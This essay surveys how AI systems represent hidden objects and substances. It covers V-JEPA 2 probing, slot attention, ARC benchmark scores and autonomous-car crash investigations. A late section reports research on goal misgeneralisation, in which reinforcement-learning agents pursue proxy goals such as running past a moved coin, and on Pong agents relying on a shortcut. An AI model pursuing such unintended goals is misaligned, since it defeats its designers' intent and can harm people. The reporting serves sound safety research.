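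The last two rows also make it hard to treat IntPhys as a general measure of what a network has learned about hidden objects. The network trained on motionless objects scored about five points higher on IntPhys than the one trained on jumping objects. But when the researchers hid a moving ball for about a second, the first network favoured the ball in only 18% of scenes, compared with 58% for the second. The networks' ranking on IntPhys also changed when the researchers calculated surprise differently.

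Training on videos of real hands showed even more clearly that a network can learn to predict hidden objects and still do badly on the IntPhys benchmark. The researchers added images of coins to videos of hands closing and reopening, and trained both the encoder and the predictor. On new videos, the network usually predicted a coin if the hand had closed on one, and an empty hand if someone had taken the coin away first. However, its accuracy on IntPhys fell to about 30%, well below chance. The coin test used only 12 new events, so it shows that the network learned something about coins in hands, but not how reliably it applies what it learned.

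If these results hold up, a high score on IntPhys is not good evidence of object permanence, and the third premise of the argument against core knowledge fails. A network may still be able to learn object permanence from video. When Xie and Alanwar continued training a V-JEPA 2 network on natural video, using the same kind of missing blocks as in its original training, it kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The network was given no explicit information about objects. But it still lost track of stationary balls in most scenes, which would be strange if it had learned that objects persist. It may have learned something closer to "moving things keep moving".

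When blocks went missing partway through a clip, the network made the opposite mistake. It kept predicting stationary balls, but after about a second it usually predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. Natural video can therefore teach a network some of what infants seem to expect, and which parts it learns depends on what it has to predict. Infants may learn in a similar way, but these experiments are not evidence that they start from nothing, and the chicks in Wood's experiments did not need to see anything hidden to expect hidden objects to persist.

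The 3,000 training steps also gave the network less than an understanding of containers. The researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of animation. After this training, they showed it a moving ball disappearing from view and then revealed that the ball was gone. Between the disappearance and the reveal, the network continued to favour the ball for about a second and a half in most scenes. Xie and Alanwar therefore call what it learned a prior, meaning a strong expectation that it applies to a scene regardless of later evidence.

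They acknowledge limits to their findings. Almost all the tests used animations from a single program, with one speed and simple backgrounds, and they did not run the same test on film of real objects passing behind others. They did not examine newer relatives of V-JEPA 2, including one that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, or try the probe on a system with built-in memory such as ADEPT, which would have shown how high the probe's scores can go. Their version of the IntPhys test also did not reproduce some published scores, so the details of the comparison with IntPhys may change.

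Tests of two other kinds of network suggest that V-JEPA 2 isn't unusual. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, kept almost no information about a hidden ball. Cosmos represented a ball inside a box in most scenes where the box stayed still, but did not do so reliably when the box moved. Xie and Alanwar also tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks in which coins and balls disappear. Its prediction error rose and fell with the amount of movement in the film, and was otherwise unrelated to the moments that viewers had found surprising.

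### How the encoder represents impossible events

If V-JEPA 2's encoder has so much information about objects, it might contain something like ADEPT's list of them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such a list. They trained simple classifiers on the activity in each layer of the encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Classifiers trained on the early layers were right about half the time. Accuracy rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the last layers.

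The classifiers' accuracy shows that V-JEPA 2 encodes information that can be used to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so V-JEPA 2 may not make this distinction itself. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that the encoder represents much that the predictor doesn't use.

Judging whether a ball can move in a certain way should depend on the ball's direction. A physics simulator would store that direction in one variable and use it in every calculation. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads direction over 40 to 50 features, which overlap very little with the features that distinguish possible from impossible events. The network also spreads information about direction across many parts of the image, including parts where the ball isn't. It seems to have no single place that represents the ball.

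Both kinds of information depend on some of the same parts of the network. In the layers where the information appears, the researchers disabled the connections that compare nearby moments. The network's accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 52%, close to chance, while its accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 34% to 30%.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 works more like a collection of rules of thumb than like a physics simulator. This is a reasonable reading, but they studied simple motion and a few kinds of impossible event, and networks that generate video may work differently. The network could also still have object permanence, since an infant's brain might represent a hidden cup in an equally scattered way. The researchers point out that the brains of monkeys and other primates represent direction of movement across many cells.

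### Worlds that stop when nobody is looking

Some video models generate a scene that the user can explore by moving the camera. To be convincing, such a model needs more than object permanence. If the camera turns away from a bath while the tap is running, the bath should still be there when the camera returns, and it should contain more water.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports on 9,600 videos from 23 models. When something went out of view and came back, the models tended to continue from the state in which it had disappeared. In the bath example, the water would still be at the old level. Larger models were not always better. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of a model called Wan scored 0.66 on a measure of whether things were in the right state when they came back into view, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.62.

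This failure differs from V-JEPA 2's. A model that brings back the bath with the old amount of water has kept track of the bath but not of the change in its water level while it was out of view. It resembles the network that predicted a hidden ball had stopped where it was last visible. Both would pass a permanence test that used only stationary objects, such as a toy under a cloth.

*Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) argues that researchers are partly wrong to blame the models. The software that runs them often deletes their internal state after each request, on the assumption that the state can be recomputed from the video so far. For some models it can't, so when the user returns to a place, the model no longer has the information it needs. Lin's objection is plausible when someone explores a scene over several requests. It can't explain a failure within a single request, and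 it doesn't apply to Xie and Alanwar's results, because V-JEPA 2 still had the earlier frames as input when it made its prediction.

Other researchers avoid relying on the network's memory. *WorldRuler* (2026) describes a system that stores the state of each object separately and updates it with explicit rules, whether or not the object is in view. The video generator must then follow the stored state. As in ADEPT, a hidden object persists because the designers built the system to keep a record of it.

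## Whether separate object and substance representations improve generalisation

ADEPT and WorldRuler keep track of hidden objects because their designers gave them a record of each one. Many researchers expect an object-centric representation, which has a separate part for each object, to bring a broader benefit: a system that has one should cope better with scenes it has never met. The usual argument is:

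1. Most new scenes are new combinations of familiar objects.
2. There are too many combinations for any learner to see them all, but far fewer objects.
3. A learner that represents objects separately can use what it knows about an object in any combination.
4. Such a learner will therefore handle new scenes better than one that represents each scene as a whole.

### Thirty pairs and a thousand scenes

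If a shelf has three positions and each holds one of ten types of object, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible scenes but only 10 × 3 = 30 pairs of an object type and a position. Each scene contains three pairs, so ten well-chosen scenes can include all 30. A learner that could generalise from these pairs could then handle the other 990 scenes.

For this to work, the learner must be able to divide a picture into its objects, even when it has never seen that combination. It must also be able to learn about each pair separately. Suppose it has to predict how much the shelf sags, and each pair adds a fixed amount. If the learner sees only the total sag, ten scenes aren't enough. It needs at least 28, because the totals depend on 28 independent numbers. (There are 30 amounts, but two are redundant because adding a constant to all the amounts for one position and subtracting it from all those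 for another changes no total.) A picture is more helpful than a total because it shows each object in its own place.

Finally, the objects must not affect each other in ways that matter to the task. If one might be a magnet and another a nail, the learner has to learn about pairs of objects. There are 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 such pairs, and seeing them all takes at least 100 scenes. If all three objects interact in ways that no pair reveals, the learner has to see all 1,000 scenes.

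### How slot attention works

PLATO received masks that marked the objects in its videos. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a method that finds the objects itself. An ordinary network first turns the picture into a grid of features, each describing one patch. Slot attention then sorts the patches into a small number of slots, which are sets of numbers that can each describe one object:

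1. Each slot starts with random values.
2. The network calculates how well each patch matches each slot.
3. The slots compete for every patch. If *m*<sub>ij</sub> is the match between patch *i* and slot *j*, the slot's share of the patch is *e* to the power *m*<sub>ij</sub>, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the slots. The shares of a patch always add up to 1.
4. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares.
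5. A learned rule combines this average with the slot's old values.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, usually three times in all.

In an invented example with two slots, a patch of a cup matches slot A with a score of 2 and slot B with a score of 0, so A gets *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 88%, of the patch and B gets 12%. A patch of the table scores 0 with A and 1 with B, so A gets 27% and B gets 73%. Slot A's average is then 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, cup, and slot B's is 86% table. In the next round, A will probably match the cup better.

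The network learns by redrawing the picture. It draws an image from each slot separately, combines these images and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference from the original. It receives no labels, but redrawing the picture this way is easier if each slot describes one object. Locatello and colleagues scored how well the slots matched the true objects, with 100 for a perfect match. On scenes with up to six simple solids, slot attention scored 98.8, compared with 60.4 for an ordinary network in its place.

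Slots also help with one of Marcus's objections to the small networks of the 1990s, that they couldn't represent two identical balls as two separate objects. Any slot can describe any object, so two identical balls can occupy two slots. The designers built in a strong inductive bias towards dividing a scene into a few parts, but nothing about cohesion, solidity or permanence.

### What researchers have proved

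Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* that a network can recover the objects in a scene without labels under certain conditions, one of which is that no pixel depends on more than one object. To measure how far the image a network generates departs from this condition, they multiply how strongly a pixel responds to one slot by how strongly it responds to another, then add up the products for all pixels and pairs of slots. The sum is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot.

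The other main condition is that the parts of an object share information. Suppose that three numbers, for position, size and colour, determine how a cup looks. Each half of the cup depends on all three, so describing the halves separately takes six numbers, but describing the whole cup takes only three. Two unrelated cups take six numbers whether they are described separately or together. This gives a mathematical reason to treat a cup as one object, and it is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, since the halves of a cup share a position and move together. The condition doesn't depend on how often things appear together, so a cup and a table still count as separate objects even though cups are usually seen with tables.

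The proof assumes that any combination of objects could occur in training, so it doesn't cover new combinations. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to new combinations in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. In their version, the training scenes must include every state of each object, but not every combination of states. If the training set contains two scenes, it must also contain everything in between.

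Suppose two balls can each be at any height from 0 to 1, but always stay within 0.1 of each other during training. Each ball visits every height, but the training data cover only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the possible combinations of heights, and never include one ball at the top with the other at the bottom.

The proof requires the network to draw each slot separately and add the results, so that a ball at the top looks the same wherever the other ball is. The network must also be able to recover the slots from its own drawings of new combinations. To train this ability, the researchers shuffle the slots from two training pictures into a new combination, have the network draw it, and then have it recover the slots from the drawing. The error is the difference between the recovered slots and the slots used to make the drawing.

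They tested slot attention on pictures of two simple shapes, adding one requirement at a time. A score of 1 means that the slots contained all the information about the objects:

| Network | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard slot attention | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Adds up separate drawings | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Also practises on shuffled slots | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Also starts from fixed slots instead of random ones | 0.99 | 0.94 |

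Slots alone therefore did not let standard slot attention generalise fully, even in very simple scenes. Most of the improvement came from training on new combinations that the network generated.

Real scenes often break the conditions. Brady and colleagues mention reflections, translucent things and the edges where one object hides part of another, because the pixels there depend on more than one object. A glass of water has all three. Wiedemer and colleagues left overlapping shapes out of their pictures, so their theory doesn't cover a cup going behind a screen. The conditions guarantee generalisation, but a network might still generalise without meeting them.

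### Tests with unfamiliar scenes

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of robustness in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained four kinds of object-centric network on simple computer-generated scenes and then changed the scenes. In some, they gave one object the texture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. The networks could usually still describe the other objects accurately, as the argument predicts, but often did much worse on the changed object. They separated objects almost as well when more were added, but often much less well when the picture was cropped. Networks that compressed the whole scene into one code generally described objects less accurately, though sometimes only slightly, and they were a weak comparison by later standards.

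A fairer comparison needs a strong unstructured network. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2, a widely used image network that represents a picture as 256 patches, with a version that uses slot attention to condense those patches into seven slots. A second network then learned to answer questions about the picture from one representation or the other.

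In one set of scenes, the researchers defined 192 objects by their shape, size and material. They kept 20% of these for the test and trained the readers on scenes made from 80%, 40% or 20% of them. The test objects were new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube for a learner that has seen only red cubes and blue spheres. The table shows the percentage of questions about the new objects that each reader answered correctly:

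| Share of objects seen in training | Small reader, patches | Small reader, slots | Large reader, patches | Large reader, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots clearly helped the small reader. The large reader did better with patches after the most varied training, and equally well with either after the least varied. In two other sets of scenes, slots raised the small reader's score by at most 1.6 percentage points, and the large reader was usually slightly better with patches. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is scarce. That is a reasonable summary, but it suggests that slots are more a way to save resources than a requirement for generalisation. In one set of scenes, patches matched slots after 1.5 times as much computation.

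The number of slots doesn't explain their advantage. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with a standard method lowered the small reader's score after the most varied training by 16.5 points, while slot attention raised it by 7. Variety in training mattered more than the number of pictures. Training on about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set nearly always worked as well as training on 40,000 from the next most varied set.

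The most telling result may come from a reader that was given the true properties of every object, which is as good as an object-centric representation can be. After the most varied training it answered almost every question about new objects correctly, but after the least varied it had trouble reaching 80%. Step 3 of the argument can therefore fail even when the objects are perfectly separate, because the reader also has to learn to use each property independently of the others. Slots only separate whole objects, so an object's shape and material can still be mixed together within a slot. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) does report that object-centric networks can generalise to new combinations of properties, though in simpler images.

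All these scenes were synthetic. For photographs, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that slots are no longer the best way to separate objects. Segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from already outlined examples, do it much better. On a test with 11 to 23 objects per scene, one such model's outlines overlapped the true ones by 63.8%, compared with 29.9% for the best slot method.

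The researchers then checked whether separating objects makes a classifier more robust. Image classifiers often rely on the background, and may take a land bird for a water bird if it is standing in front of a lake. The researchers cut out every object, put each on a plain grey background and had a classifier called CLIP identify one of them. They chose the cut-out in two ways. One was automatic, and took the cut-out about which a group of classifiers was most certain. The other used the right answer, and took the cut-out that CLIP was most likely to classify correctly:

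| Test | Whole picture | Cut-out chosen automatically | Cut-out chosen with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| Cars on misleading backgrounds (UrbanCars) | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Objects on swapped backgrounds (ImageNet-9) | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Objects on generated backgrounds (ImageNet-D) | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

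Rubinstein and colleagues present the last column only as what separating objects could achieve, because it relies on the right answer, which a system in use wouldn't have. When the system chose the object automatically, separating objects helped a lot on one test, helped less on two and made results worse on the other. A system that can separate objects therefore still has to identify which one matters.

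Robots may benefit more, because they have to act on particular things. *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, a 2026 paper on robot learning, cites a large comparison in which slots helped robots handle objects despite changes in lighting, texture and clutter.

### Things, stuff and particles

Cutting out the bird discards the background, which in these pictures is mostly water or land. Computer vision has long distinguished "things", such as cars and people, from "stuff", such as grass, sky and water. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2019) proposed a task that combines the two. A system must give every pixel a category and, for things, also identify which individual the pixel belongs to. Two adjacent cars are therefore labelled as separate individuals, but two patches of grass aren't. This is much like the difference between count and mass nouns.

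Stuff in this sense usually includes roads and walls, so it isn't the same as nonsolid substance. The people who write the list of categories decide in advance which ones are things, so the system doesn't have to discover the distinction. Slot methods don't distinguish things from stuff. Kapl and colleagues used one slot for each object a scene could contain and one more for the background, so anything that wasn't an object went into the background slot.

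A system built this way could go wrong when something pours. Suppose someone pours 300 millilitres of water from a jug equally into three cups. A system that follows individuals has to identify one of the three resulting bodies of water as the original and account for the other two. It can use the fact that 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 only if it represents amounts and can add them. Breaking a biscuit would cause the same difficulty, as it seems to for infants. This is a prediction from the design, and the tests above did not check it, because their synthetic scenes contained only solid objects that stayed whole.

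Learned particle simulators take a different approach. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, represented water, sand and a sticky goo as thousands of particles. At each step, their network links every particle to its near neighbours, passes information along the links several times and predicts each particle's acceleration. It then updates the particle's motion:

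new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × time step

new position = old position + new velocity × time step

The network uses the same learned rules for every particle, so it could simulate at least ten times as many particles as it was trained on, in new arrangements and for thousands of steps. Splitting and pouring need no special treatment, because all the particles remain afterwards.

This success supports a version of the argument about combinations in which the parts are grains rather than cups. A new splash is a new arrangement of familiar particles, and each particle interacts only with its neighbours, so the network doesn't need to have seen the whole splash before. Having reusable parts that interact locally seems to matter more here than having everyday objects.

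Particles have the opposite weakness. Nothing keeps the particles of a cup together unless the network learns cohesion or has it built in. In *Learning Particle Dynamics for Manipulating Rigid Bodies, Deformable Objects, and Fluids*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) built it in by having their network predict a single movement for all the particles of a rigid body, so their simulator treats solids and liquids differently, much as five-month-olds do. Both simulators learned from the exact positions of particles in conventional simulations. A system working from camera images of water would have to infer those positions first.

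### Shape and texture in image classifiers

Classifiers are trained on photographs without being given an explicit distinction between objects and substances, but they can still favour the cues associated with one or the other. Children extend names for solids by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers also rely on shape, using pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard classifier.

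The researchers then retrained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks, which made texture useless as a guide. The retrained network classified images by shape about 81% of the time, so the earlier texture bias came largely from the training data. It was also more accurate on images with noise and other distortions. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two effects and concluded that the varied styles made the network robust, and that the shape bias, which had at first seemed to be the reason, was a by-product.

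Larger networks have moved closer to people in how often they give shape answers. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported 87% shape answers for a network with no slots. The wording of the prompt also matters, at least for models that take both pictures and text. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that changing it moved the share of shape answers between 49% and 72%.

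Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, dispute the original finding. A picture whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either. They removed one kind of cue at a time and found that the older networks depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that newer ones depended on it less.

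All the categories in the original test were objects, such as cats, cars and bottles, so classifying by texture always counted as a mistake. Like the naming tests with vision-language models, this test therefore can't show whether a network would switch to texture for substances such as sand or custard.

### ARC and the need for built-in priors

Giving a network the right category in advance can help. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained networks to predict where an actor would go next. Animate actors, such as people, followed an object to its new place, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, repeated their earlier path. With actors it had never seen, a network that received the label "animate" or "inanimate" was always right after brief training. One without the label was right 65% of the time.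 But the label determined which rule applied, which accounts for much of this advantage. On an easier task with familiar actors, four times as much data raised the unlabelled network's accuracy from about 80% to 87%, which suggests that it was slowly learning the distinction.

The ARC benchmarks raise the same question on a larger scale. François Chollet introduced the original in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to move the red shape until it touches the blue one. Chollet designed the puzzles to require little beyond the priors that Spelke and others attribute to core knowledge. These priors concern objectness (cohesion, persistence and contact), goals, numbers and simple geometry.

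If solvers needed designers to build these priors in, general-purpose models should do badly. For years they did, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, verified a score of 97.5% on the original puzzles for Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, and the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the best AI model 0.50%. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model:

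| Harness (the software that connects the model to the games) | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 37-point gap comes from the software around the model, so the score partly measures how well the whole system keeps track of what has happened so far.

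These results make it hard to argue that a solver needs a hand-built module for objects, unless the leading models have one that their makers haven't described. But they don't show that a system can do without the priors. Chollet's puzzles are designed for solvers that have a notion of an object. The score doesn't depend on whether that notion is innate or learned, and a model could have learned it from text, pictures or practice on similar puzzles.

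A score also doesn't show how a model represents the grid. The model might keep something like a slot for each shape, spread the information over thousands of units, or write a short program that groups neighbouring cells of the same colour. Grouping by colour is unusually easy in these grids because they have flat colours and no shadows or reflections. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings while it plays to tell these possibilities apart, for example by hiding a shape and checking what the model predicts in its place, as Xie and Alanwar did with V-JEPA 2.

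## Whether safe generalisation depends on these categories

A model that misreads an ARC puzzle loses a point, but a driverless car that misreads a street can kill someone. Safe generalisation means behaving as the designers intended, and avoiding serious harm, in situations unlike those in training. Both conditions are needed because a system can meet one without the other. A car that stops for every puddle does little harm but doesn't drive as its designers intended. A car can also follow its design exactly and hit someone in a situation nobody foresaw.

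The argument that safe generalisation depends on the categories of object and substance goes like this:

1. To act safely in a new situation, a system must pick out the things that its goals and rules concern.
2. To pick them out, it must keep track of what persists and distinguish objects from substances.
3. Training alone may not give it these abilities.
4. Designers should therefore build the abilities in or verify that the system has them.

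To follow the rule "don't run people over" in an unfamiliar street, a car has to allow for a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van, and brake for a person but not for a cloud of steam. The first premise is plausible for rules that name particular things, as this one does. It isn't true of every safety measure, since a limit of five miles an hour makes a car safer even if the car can't identify anything. Crash investigations are a good place to test the second premise, although crashes seldom have a single cause.

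### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation, uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

The software classified each thing it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the thing's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a typical goal for its class. For instance, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave "other" things no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever a thing's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and so had only a single position, which was not enough to calculate speed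 or direction.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
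| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The delay mattered. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. From about 20 m/s (45 mph), the car would travel

20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 metres

while its braking increased, and another 16 metres before it stopped, or 42 metres in all. The recorded speeds put the car about 50 metres from the point of impact with 2.6 seconds to go, so it could still have stopped if the brakes had responded at once. With 1.2 seconds to go, it was only about 22 metres away.

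In effect, the software treated an object as new whenever its label changed. Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds instead tracked an object by its path and ignored its kind, which would have worked better in Tempe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

That change might not have been enough to prevent the crash. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history to use but still predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

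Other safeguards also failed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking, and its own software delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency. The crash supports the second premise to the extent that the car lacked information it needed because it lost track of a persisting thing, but it doesn't show that better tracking alone would have saved the pedestrian.

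### The collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise released an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

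After a collision, the software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the last tracked position of whatever the car had struck. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, and the tracking was intermittent. The software wrongly registered a side collision and directed the car to pull over. The car could have stayed in its lane, which was already the outermost, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge.

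The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly while she was under the car, but did not track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification made no difference to what the car did after the impact. Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it could respond cautiously without recognising a pedestrian. But it still had to locate what it had hit. An adult who saw someone fall in front of a car, felt a bump and didn't see her come out again would use object permanence to infer that she was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

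The case is not a clean test of object permanence, though, because part of the woman was still in view. A simpler rule, to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle, would also have prevented the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. Cruise did not explain whether the update improved the tracking or changed how the car responded. The car may have been unable to avoid the first impact anyway, because it would have had to start braking at about the moment the woman landed in its lane.

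### Wet concrete and floodwater

In August 2023, another Cruise car got stuck in freshly poured concrete at a San Francisco roadworks, the *New York Times* reported. Wet concrete can look much like a finished road until something heavy rests on it. The infants who expected a pipe to sink into water had an easier task, because they had first seen the water move. But the car could have avoided the concrete without knowing anything about substances, by keeping out of the area the city had marked off with cones.

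Floodwater has caused more trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) adds that the flooded Salado Creek in San Antonio swept the car away, and that crews recovered it four days later. Another Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city earlier that month. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

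The car had detected the water, so the failure came between detecting it and deciding to stop, not in distinguishing a substance from a solid road. Waymo left the cause blank on the recall form. The Next Web attributes the accident to the lack of any condition that forces the car to stop for water, which fits the facts but is the outlet's own explanation. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather.

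Stopping for all water would not be a good fix either. The Independent's *Waymo robotaxi in puddle gaffe just months before its London launch* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that held up traffic at a puddle which other vehicles drove through easily. Whether a car should stop depends on the water's depth, which is hard to judge because the water hides the road. A car can estimate the depth from a map of road heights, because still water has a level surface. If the road is 100.0 metres above sea level where the water begins and 99.4 metres at its lowest point, the water is up to 0.6 metres deep. This calculation uses knowledge of both substances and hidden objects, since it assumes that liquids lie level and that the road is still there under the water. It does not account for currents or for floods that wash the road away.

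Other recalls from 2026 have little to do with either category. A car can locate a police officer's hand perfectly, for example, and still respond incorrectly to the signal. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

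These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show how often cars fail. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles, in which its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

### Picking out the right things for the wrong goal

A system can also identify every object correctly and still behave in a way nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

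The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to train agents to play a game called CoinRun. They rewarded the agents for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

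Perhaps these agents never distinguished the coin from its surroundings. That is harder to argue for another experiment, in which agents collected keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest they opened. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When tested with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. They could clearly pick out the keys, but had learned to treat them as worth collecting even when they had no use.

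A third experiment resembles the naming tests with children. Researchers trained agents to reach an item of a particular colour and shape, then made them choose between an item that matched only in colour and one that matched only in shape. The agents tended to choose the colour match. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found that the preference could change when only the random seed for training changed, so chance partly determined how each agent resolved the ambiguity that the rewards had left in the goal.

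These results show that a system with the categories may still need much more to be safe. They are consistent with the second premise, which is only that the categories are necessary.

Representing objects explicitly can make such problems easier to find. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents agents that list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action by rules that a person can read. In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's. The rules showed that an agent was using the opponent's paddle to position its own.

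Ordinary deep networks had also learned to depend on the opponent, and they played badly when the researchers hid it. This dependence could not be seen from their high scores in the normal game. The researchers could simply remove the opponent's paddle from the object-based agent's inputs and train the agent to follow the ball.

The object-based agent therefore learned the shortcut too, but its designers could see the problem and knew what to change. This was an unusually easy case, because Pong has only three moving objects and the designers chose the list of objects. In later work on simplified Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents of several designs did much worse when a game became easier in a way they had not met in training, for example when the opponent in Pong stopped moving after it hit the ball.

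### Whether a system's categories match ours

The researchers could read the Pong agent's rules because they had chosen its categories. A system that learns its own categories may divide the world differently. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a system's model correspond to the things people care about. De Blanc described a version of it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If we define an agent's goal in terms of cups, and the agent later adopts a model of the world that contains only particles, someone has to specify which arrangements of particles count as cups.

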